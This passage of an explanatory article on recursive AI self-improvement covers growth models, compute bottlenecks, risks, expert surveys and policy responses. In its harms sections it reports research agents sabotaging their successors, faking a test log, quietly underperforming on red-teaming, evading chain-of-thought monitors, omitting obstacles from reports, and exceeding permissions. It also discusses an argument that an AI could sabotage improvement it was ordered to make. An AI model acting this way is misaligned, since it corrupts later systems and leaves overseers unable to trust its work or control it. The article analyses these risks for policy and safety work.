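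Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli collected their result alongside estimates for chess programs, by a group led by Ege Erdil, and for language models and image recognition, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

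| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's group, chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden, adjusted from image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | – | 1–4 |

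Only the last two ranges lie entirely at or above 1. The highest central value is for language models, the relevant field, but it includes the benefit of fast-growing compute. Davidson and Houlden subtract this benefit because the number of chips would be fixed.

Their r of 1.2 also gives a slower acceleration than in the worked example, because they put λ at 0.6 instead of 1 and assume that doubling the thinking without adding compute for experiments multiplies research effort by only about 1.4. Each doubling then takes about 0.97 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89.

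Most of the dramatic progress they describe comes from the initial jump in research speed. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and estimate that software progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They assume software had been doubling every three months, so at the median the first doubling would take about 11 days. Software could therefore improve a lot before r matters very much.

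Davidson and Houlden also let r fall as software approaches a limit, which they place 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the starting point. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. In their simulations, about 60% of runs produce more than three years of overall AI progress in one year, and about 20% produce more than ten. The distance to the limit is their weakest input. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them conceded that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulations allow, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

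### When people still do part of the work

Davidson and Houlden assume full automation, which no laboratory has reached. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, dropped this assumption. The usual formula adds all researchers into one quantity, *R*. He considers this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

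Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can do. Software progress increases efficiency, the amount of research work each chip does on the tasks AI can already do. It also increases capability, the share of tasks AI can do.

Efficiency alone isn't enough. If people still do 10% of the work and no task can substitute for another, research can never go more than ten times as fast, even with unlimited AI labour, because it has to wait for the people. Economists call this kind of drag a Baumol effect. The limit depends heavily on how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. Under Tadepalli's middle assumption about this, research could go about 370 times as fast with people still doing 10% of the work.

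A software explosion needs AI to become both more capable and more efficient, and each kind of progress has its own version of r that must exceed 1. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the laboratory only spreads the same chips over more tasks. The number of automated researchers stays the same, and each new discovery is still harder than the last. Automation doesn't have to be complete, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

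Tadepalli estimated that software efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. He relied mainly on how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen, and combined this with three estimates based on training. Staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so software efficiency doubled only slightly more often than the workforce did, giving an r of 1.07.

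Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli used the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By METR's figures, the horizon at 50% success has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He calculated from the spread of task lengths in METR's test that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting r for capability is 3.45, well above 1.

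He then varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges he chose. His firmer result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws.

The capability figure seems less secure than its distance from 1 suggests, because it assumes that AI is improving as fast at real research tasks as at METR's software tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam cites OpenAI figures showing that the length of internal research tasks its models could do reliably barely changed in the first seven months of 2026. If progress on real research is closer to that, capability could be the tighter constraint after all.

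Cunningham and colleagues show that progress can also accelerate temporarily when AI improves only one part of the development process. It stalls once that part uses little compute, unless AI starts improving the other parts as well. The same limit applied to Google's matrix-multiplication kernel, where even a perfect result would have saved little of Gemini's training time.

Cunningham and colleagues think such lopsided progress is likely, because AI improves fastest where results are easy to check. They say that "narrow" capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, could accelerate while the broad capabilities that the rest of the economy needs improve much more slowly. AI would still be helping to improve AI, but most people outside the laboratories might notice it mainly as faster progress in mathematics and code.

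### When thinking can't replace experiments

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a laboratory gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers may have to wait to run their tests. Optimists reply that good researchers need less compute because they design smaller experiments, choose the promising ones and stop failures early.

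The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between research compute and thinking, which measures how easily one can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this elasticity implies for a laboratory with fully automated researchers and a fixed supply of chips.

If the elasticity is above 1, thinking can make up for missing compute, and the condition λ > β still applies. If it is exactly 1, only part of λ counts. If thinking and compute were equally important, for example, λ would have to be more than twice β. If the elasticity is below 1, compute caps research effort however many automated researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if β were negative, meaning that discoveries made further discoveries easier. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers could have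 set off an explosion on its own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a laboratory can easily replace researchers' thinking with compute, it should respond by buying much more compute per researcher.

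Their two models produced opposite results. In the first, they counted raw compute and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, suggesting that compute and thinking are good substitutes. In the second, they counted how many experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest AI models. Those experiments have required more compute as AI models have grown. The second estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

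Neither result is strong. The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu say that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but the substitutes estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, and to 1.49 with a large margin of error when they used only data from 2020 onwards. Neither figure can be statistically distinguished from 1, the dividing line. The near-zero estimate held up better across the checks but depends on a stronger assumption. With no direct data on research compute, Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Getting the fraction wrong wouldn't bias the estimate if the true fraction was constant, but it would if the fraction changed, because the second model would then treat the number of large experiments as constant when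 it wasn't.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose an experiment in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compares their progress. They admit it would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The most promising way around the bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If a laboratory can predict how a change will affect its largest model from a test a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would need. This would matter to Whitfill and Wu's conditions if each generation of AI got better at such predictions than the last, since compute would then go further and further. A constant saving wouldn't alter the conditions.

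Training compute could be a bottleneck too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones, so some methods may help only in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With compute fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until algorithm quality equals training compute.

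Compute probably wouldn't stay fixed for years, though. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. Acceleration is easier to sustain with this economic loop than with software feedback alone. But the loop is slower, because it requires building data centres and power supplies.

### When some steps take fixed time

The simple model also assumes that only the number of researchers limits the speed of research, but training a model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson concluded that there are possible ways around this delay. One is to use part of each software improvement to shorten training runs instead of making models better. Davidson and Houlden simulated this and found that it didn't change their broad conclusion.

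In the worked example with r = 1.2, a delay that kept every doubling to at least four months would have no effect until after the seventh doubling. From then on, software would double every four months, so ten doublings would take 53 months instead of 50. By month 73, when the original formula reached infinity, software would have doubled about 15 times.

So a minimum delay barely affects the early years but prevents growth from becoming infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar conclusion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time needed for one cycle of the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. He also identifies a neglected middle class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, though it might still be explosive for people living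 through it.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Fast progress is poor evidence that gains are compounding. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why with a reproduction number, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

reproduction number = χ × *a* ÷ (rate at which progress gets harder)

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Under full automation, *a* corresponds to λ and the rate of hardening to β, so the reproduction number equals r if none of the benefit is lost. If r is 1.2 and a fifth of the benefit is lost, the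 reproduction number is 0.96.

In Burtsev's basic model, spending more money or hiring more people speeds everything up without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory could therefore improve its models very quickly while its reproduction number was well below 1. Progress could also look ordinary for some time after the number passed 1, because the extra growth starts small. The delay between generations limits how fast gains can compound. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than 1.5 times every six months, however much the laboratory spends.

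Burtsev also shows that a loop below 1 can still speed up progress. In his scenario without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and artificial superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback that never reaches 1 brings AGI forward by less than three years but superintelligence by 22. With strong feedback, the gap between the two shrinks from 72 years to under six months, after which progress slows as easy discoveries run out. These dates aren't forecasts, because he chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour.

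Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose each unit of improvement at one laboratory leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 at its rival, and the same holds in reverse. Each laboratory is below 1 by itself. But if both improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, for a total of 1.1. The industry as a whole is therefore above 1, which anyone measuring a single company would miss.

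Cunningham and colleagues have tried to put a number on the present loop. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which is r. They put it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of AI capability to better algorithms. They put it at 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.
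- The response of research effort to AI capability, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

For the product to exceed 1, the last quantity has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher on the index than Opus 4.7.

To see how close AI has come, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet was released in February 2025, the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true return is probably lower. But 9% is an average over more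 than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

The conclusion is sensitive to the first quantity. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 1.5 times, for small models, to ten times, for the whole process of developing a model. If the tenfold estimate is right and research inputs still tripled, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so the rough 9% would be enough. But if Claude only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the return would be about 4% per point, below even the lower threshold.

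Naam is more pessimistic, estimating that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, while for Cunningham and colleagues the shortfall is less than a factor of two. Their threshold would give a gap as wide as Naam's only if those 16 points had made research just 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, approximately. That isn't absurd, since writing code faster is only part of doing research faster. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, and to become superhuman in areas such as formal mathematics where a machine can check every answer, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

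Better data on efficiency would narrow the disagreement most. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs together. The laboratories could measure it much better than outsiders because they know how much compute they used to train their recent models. Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to publish those figures.

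## What harm could it do, and what could reduce the danger?

Some of the harm people fear from recursive self-improvement could happen even if r never rises above 1. A loop too weak to sustain itself could still fit several years of progress into one, and a single corrupted training run could do damage without any acceleration.

The possible harm depends on what recursive self-improvement produces. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes three outcomes that people seem to have in mind when they imagine it taking off. In the mildest, AI gets far better at hacking and proving theorems but stays mostly inside computers. In the next, it runs factories and robots directly, though people can still follow its reasoning. In the last, people can't understand what it is doing well enough to give useful feedback. A "high impact" rating can therefore mean anything from a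 broken internet to a world that people no longer understand. Conitzer isn't sure that anyone has thought hard about which outcome is most likely.

### Capability that outruns tests and laws

Testers may need months to find out what a model can do, and legislatures usually need years to respond. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, will spend four months inside OpenAI on one assessment, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate was that full automation would make software progress eight times as fast. At that speed, four months would bring as much progress as 32 months did before, and Apollo's report might describe models that OpenAI had already replaced.

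If AI recursively improved itself, governments could recognise new threats too late to prepare defences or coordinate with other countries. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives weapons development and cyberattacks as examples.

Tests of AI models are already going out of date quickly, sometimes within a few model releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network as its hardest test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra then completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. However, a setup error gave the Astra models more access at the start than AISI intended, and a real attacker would also have to break in and outpace any security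 team. AISI is now preparing a harder version.

Anthropic is less worried about the pace of change outside the laboratory. In a passage that Conitzer quotes from *When AI builds itself*, the company points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades or make elections happen sooner. This is a good reason to expect many of the benefits to arrive slowly. It is less reassuring about harm, because a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for these processes, and slow elections and legislation also delay the response.

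### A research agent that corrupts its successor

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a system does AI research, it can affect the next model before that model is trained. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which governs the extra safeguards for its most capable models, covers self-improvement partly because it could create new problems for human control.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that the company rated High for self-improvement, describes how an AI research agent could cause harm. The agent could tamper with tests or their results, produce unsuitable training data, leave weaknesses in research software, or mislead people about experiments. Each of these acts could look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. If one got past automated checks and human reviewers, it could undermine the research and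 safety measures behind later models.

Recursion makes this worse because the damaged model may do the next round of research, and it might repeat the fault or be worse at noticing it. An agent can do harm without a hostile plan. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agent faked a test log and then relied on it, and a research agent that did the same could mislead a whole laboratory.

Reviewing an agent's work helps, but less than a high catch rate suggests. Suppose an agent submits 20 corrupted contributions and reviewers have an independent 95% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. But the reviewers would almost certainly catch some of the 20, which should prompt the laboratory to recheck everything else the agent had touched. A lot therefore depends on whether the laboratory can tell sabotage from an honest mistake, and whether it will stop work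 to find out.

A 95% catch rate may also be optimistic. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model quietly underperforming on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The underperformance may have come from training the model to avoid harmful requests, and holding back isn't the same as sabotage. But a laboratory that relied on the model to find weaknesses would have had false confidence in its defences.

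The later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, OpenAI also found it better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. These behaviors make it harder to detect a hidden goal by asking the model what it did or reading its reasoning, two of the easiest methods, though neither result establishes that the model has such a goal.

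### Theft and subversion of agents with insider access

An outsider who wants to influence a future model could target the agents that help build it. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, that research agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly shape the systems it works on without stealing anything. A rogue employee could do the same, and would already know which checks to avoid.

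Theft spreads the danger further, because an automated researcher, unlike an ordinary model, gives the thief a way to make better tools. The thief would still need chips for the experiments, so a criminal group would probably gain much less than a state with its own data centres. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* also considers models that copy themselves out of the laboratory, and OpenAI's threat model includes research agents that obtain passwords or model weights.

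Agents have already exceeded their permissions during research. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. OpenAI had told it to share results only on the company's internal chat, but it published them on GitHub, a code-sharing website, as the public benchmark's instructions told contestants to do. It may simply have followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions.

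A more serious case followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later reported that a swarm of agents, including Astra, had taken control of an entire cluster of its research servers. Lovely (2026) complains in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* that OpenAI hasn't explained what "control" meant in practice. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether the agents could have altered research that later models depend on.

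### One company or state pulling far ahead

A small head start matters more if gains compound. In the earlier worked example, the first doubling of software takes eight months. If two laboratories follow that example and one starts eight months before the other, the leader's software is twice as good when the second laboratory starts. By the leader's tenth doubling, its software is about six times as good as the other's if r is 1.2, still twice as good if r is 1, and only about 4% better if r is 0.7.

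These figures assume that neither laboratory learns from the other. In practice the follower can narrow the gap by copying published ideas, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its models. The leader can widen it by earning more money and buying more chips.

A lead becomes decisive when the leader can stop everyone else from catching up or resisting. A company with such a lead might dominate whole industries, and a state might disable a rival's weapons or infrastructure. The leader would also need fewer human researchers, so there would be fewer people who might object or resign. This danger is more speculative than sabotage or theft, because the leader would still have to turn better software into weapons, factories or political power, and rivals may react first. But fear of a rival's lead can do harm even if the lead would never be decisive, because it gives each side a reason to hurry.

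### Would an AI want a successor?

Many accounts of AI risk assume that a capable system would improve itself if it could, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the system would have good reasons to refuse. People fear an AI more capable than themselves because they can't be sure of its goals, and an AI thinking about building its successor would have the same problem. (Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

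He gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new system starts taking apart the hardware the first one runs on. When the first AI tries to stop it, the steel collector destroys its creator, because it can't collect steel if it is switched off.

Giving the successor the same goal might not help. If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two compete for resources and the successor wins. The first AI could give both systems the goal of increasing their combined total, but training can give a system a goal that only tended to accompany the intended one. For example, the first AI might have come to value collecting steel for its own sake, while the successor might switch to aluminium because it makes cheaper paper clips.

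An AI able to improve itself would go ahead if it couldn't recognise the risk, but would wait if it recognised the risk and couldn't yet align a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks waiting is more likely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to see the danger, while alignment remains hard even for people. He predicts that progress would level off for a time near the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He also thinks AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can, citing work in algorithmic game theory.

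One weakness of this argument is that an AI could choose improvements that hardly threaten its goals, such as faster chips or better tools. These may bring smaller gains than retraining, but they could still add up. The argument is weaker still when people order the improvement. At present a company decides to train the next model, and AI systems do part of the work. If an AI openly refused, the company could retrain it, use a different model or give the job to human researchers.

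A reluctant AI could also pretend to cooperate while doing poor work, or try to make the successor share its own goals. OpenAI's threat model describes the same kind of behaviour. If Salib is right about the reasons an AI would have to avoid improving itself, it is less likely to start doing so on its own, but it has a motive for sabotage when ordered to.

There is little sign of reluctance so far. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried many and apparently made some progress. But the new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, so it did not pose the kind of threat Salib describes. A better test would be to see whether an AI works as hard on a model that will replace it.

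### When two parties decide whether to start

People have a version of Salib's problem too. A company may think recursive self-improvement is dangerous but start anyway because it expects a rival to. Participants at an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, discussed whether this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer worked out the conditions under which the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

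In his model, each of two parties decides whether to start a recursive self-improvement project. Starting is worth 1 to the party that does it. Each project causes expected damage *d*, which both parties suffer in full. If the damage adds up, each party suffers 2*d* from two projects. If it doesn't, two projects are no more dangerous than one, which would be the case if recursive self-improvement always ended in disaster or never did. The table gives one party's payoff, and the other party's is the same with the roles swapped.

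| Damage | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.25, adds up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| *d* = 0.75, adds up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| *d* = 1.5, adds up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| *d* = 1.5, doesn't add up | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When *d* is 0.25, both parties start and benefit. When *d* is 0.75, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each party does better by starting regardless of what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had started. When *d* is 1.5 and the damage adds up, neither party has reason to start.

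The last row differs because the best choice depends on what the other party does. If the other stays out, a party loses 0.5 by starting and nothing by staying out. If the other starts, the danger is already there, so a party loses 0.5 by joining in and 1.5 by staying out. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles alone, but if one does, the other might as well enjoy some too. He suggests that the AI industry could end up in this position out of habit, because companies have always pushed ahead with less dangerous methods.

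The two bad situations need different remedies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by breaking an agreement, so the agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, each party wants to stay out as long as the other does, so convincing evidence that the other has stayed out may be enough. Conitzer thinks a second project would probably add some damage, but less than the first. If it added half as much, the flammable-house problem would arise whenever *d* was between 1 and 2.

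But the evidence is enough only if both parties think the danger is large. If one party believes *d* is 0.25, it will start anyway, and the other will have a reason to follow.

Conitzer's payoffs also leave out the loss from falling behind. Suppose a party that stays out while its rival starts loses another 1 because the rival gains a lead. In the third row, it would then lose 2.5 by staying out and 2 by joining in. Each party would therefore start the project if it expected the other to, even though neither should start it without this added loss.

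### Reporting what AI does inside laboratories

Outsiders can't react to automated research they don't know about. Sarma and colleagues find that the leading laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of their progress comes from AI's own ideas. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that recent transparency laws don't focus on these indicators and that public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

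The figures that companies publish voluntarily are hard to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The figure doesn't show whether the agents were choosing experiments or tidying code, or how much of their work people threw away. Useful reporting would need common definitions, a legal duty to report, and officials with the expertise to check what companies submit. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation a budget of at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly.

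Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle to outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how fast its models were improving, but heavily redacted the public report, according to Hyperdimensional. Sceptics complained that the remaining evidence lacked rigour, and that growing spending on compute seemed to explain much of the progress. Shortly before, Anthropic had warned prospective investors in a share sale that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, a disclosure that no AI transparency law was designed to obtain.

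Even complete reporting doesn't stop anything by itself, but it would let someone with the power to act learn of a change in time. Sarma and colleagues look for policies that perform well across a range of possible trajectories. Reporting seems to fit that description, because it gives governments some warning if automation speeds up, and little is lost if automation stalls.

### Outside evaluators

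Outside evaluators could check a laboratory's claims without publishing its secrets. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

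Apollo has the assignment closest to the sabotage problem. Its team of six will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Checking the third claim is especially useful because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so records of its ordinary work are more reliable evidence.

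The agreements give less access than Altman promised. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo can interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that an independent investigation wouldn't give the company so much say. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The publication terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

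Even with full access, evaluators would struggle to review all the material. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. As AI does more of the research, there will be more to review, and evaluators will have to rely more on the kind of system they are supposed to check. They would need permanent teams and the right to delay a training run while they investigate.

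### Agreed limits

A limit could forbid the most dangerous steps while leaving the rest of AI research alone. Ball is generally critical of policies driven by fear of recursive self-improvement, but he supports laws that would keep people in practical control of how AI companies develop new models. He objects to rules so broad that they would treat any use of AI to improve AI as a danger.

It is hard to specify when starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. At the FAR.AI event, Conitzer joined a working group that was supposed to list the conditions. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing computer security to ensuring the AI wouldn't send probes across the universe. Conitzer thinks their answers differed so much because they were imagining different outcomes.

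A rule requiring human approval is easier to write, but people may approve whatever the AI recommends. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges hesitate to overrule a simple program on a familiar question, a researcher would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI. A workable limit would probably need to specify what the approver must be able to check independently, such as the origin of the training data and the results of tests that the AI couldn't alter.

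Informal limits also fail when one company stops following them. Lovely writes that companies had largely avoided a kind of training that makes models more capable but harder to understand. The Information, a technology news site, then reported that OpenAI had used such a technique in Astra. If the report is correct, OpenAI gained an advantage and its rivals now have a reason to do the same.

Laws can add penalties, although experts have doubted that lawmakers will act. In early 2025, RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 US experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They weren't optimistic that most were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical over the study's three rounds. The Hugging Face incident has since changed the politics. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A successful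 lawsuit could make carelessness expensive, but only after harm had occurred.

### A coordinated slowdown

A slowdown would give testing, law and safety research time to catch up. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for one. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies and then cooperation between countries in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since the other two steps need partners.

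A single company can pause on its own for a while. In August, OpenAI warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing. It paused a large reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller runs. So a pause can be tied to specific safety improvements. But a company that pauses alone for much longer gives its rivals time to overtake it, a disadvantage that Conitzer's game does not include.

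A coordinated slowdown would therefore need each side to verify what the others were doing. IFP proposes a consortium to develop the technology for this. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises the proposals, the aim is to make agreements possible between parties that distrust each other. The largest training runs would be hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much power, but a laboratory could much more easily hide small experiments and use them to find better methods during the pause. It could also keep buying chips, so progress afterwards might be faster than before.

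The same recommendations include extending America's lead over China, to allow more time for managing the risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. A larger lead might make it safer for the United States to slow down. But it could also convince China that it would lose by agreeing to a pause before it had caught up.

Ball adds that a slowdown has drawbacks, including slower economic growth and, if the rules covered biomedicine, slower medical progress. These drawbacks are easier to justify if people know what they would do with the extra time. One popular plan is to have AI systems work out how to align their successors. Conitzer accepts that AI could help with this, but he thinks full automation defeats the purpose. People would first have to align the AI that takes over alignment research, without its help, and that would be the last alignment work they do.

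## What have surveys and interviews of experts found?

People who answer surveys about AI, like the members of Conitzer's working group, may be imagining quite different outcomes. Most surveys ask about related subjects, such as human-level AI or human extinction, and only a few ask directly whether AI will speed up AI research.

### Ten times faster within five years

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Several of the questions refer to "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

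The first round had 352 respondents. They rated how likely this argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the question's wording, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers.

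| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

So 29% thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and 50% thought the opposite.

AI Impacts also asked respondents to suppose that HLMI existed and to estimate what would follow. These are the median answers.

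| Development | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster (for example, tenfold) | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |

Most researchers in 2016 apparently expected a large speed-up but doubted that it would come quickly. The 80% figure is weak evidence for recursive self-improvement, because a huge supply of machine workers could transform technology over thirty years even if AI stopped improving. The two-year figures, which are low, are closer to what people mean by an intelligence explosion.

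The argument is also about technology as a whole. A respondent who expected AI software to advance very quickly, but clinical trials to slow progress in medicine, could reasonably have called the argument unlikely while believing in a software explosion.

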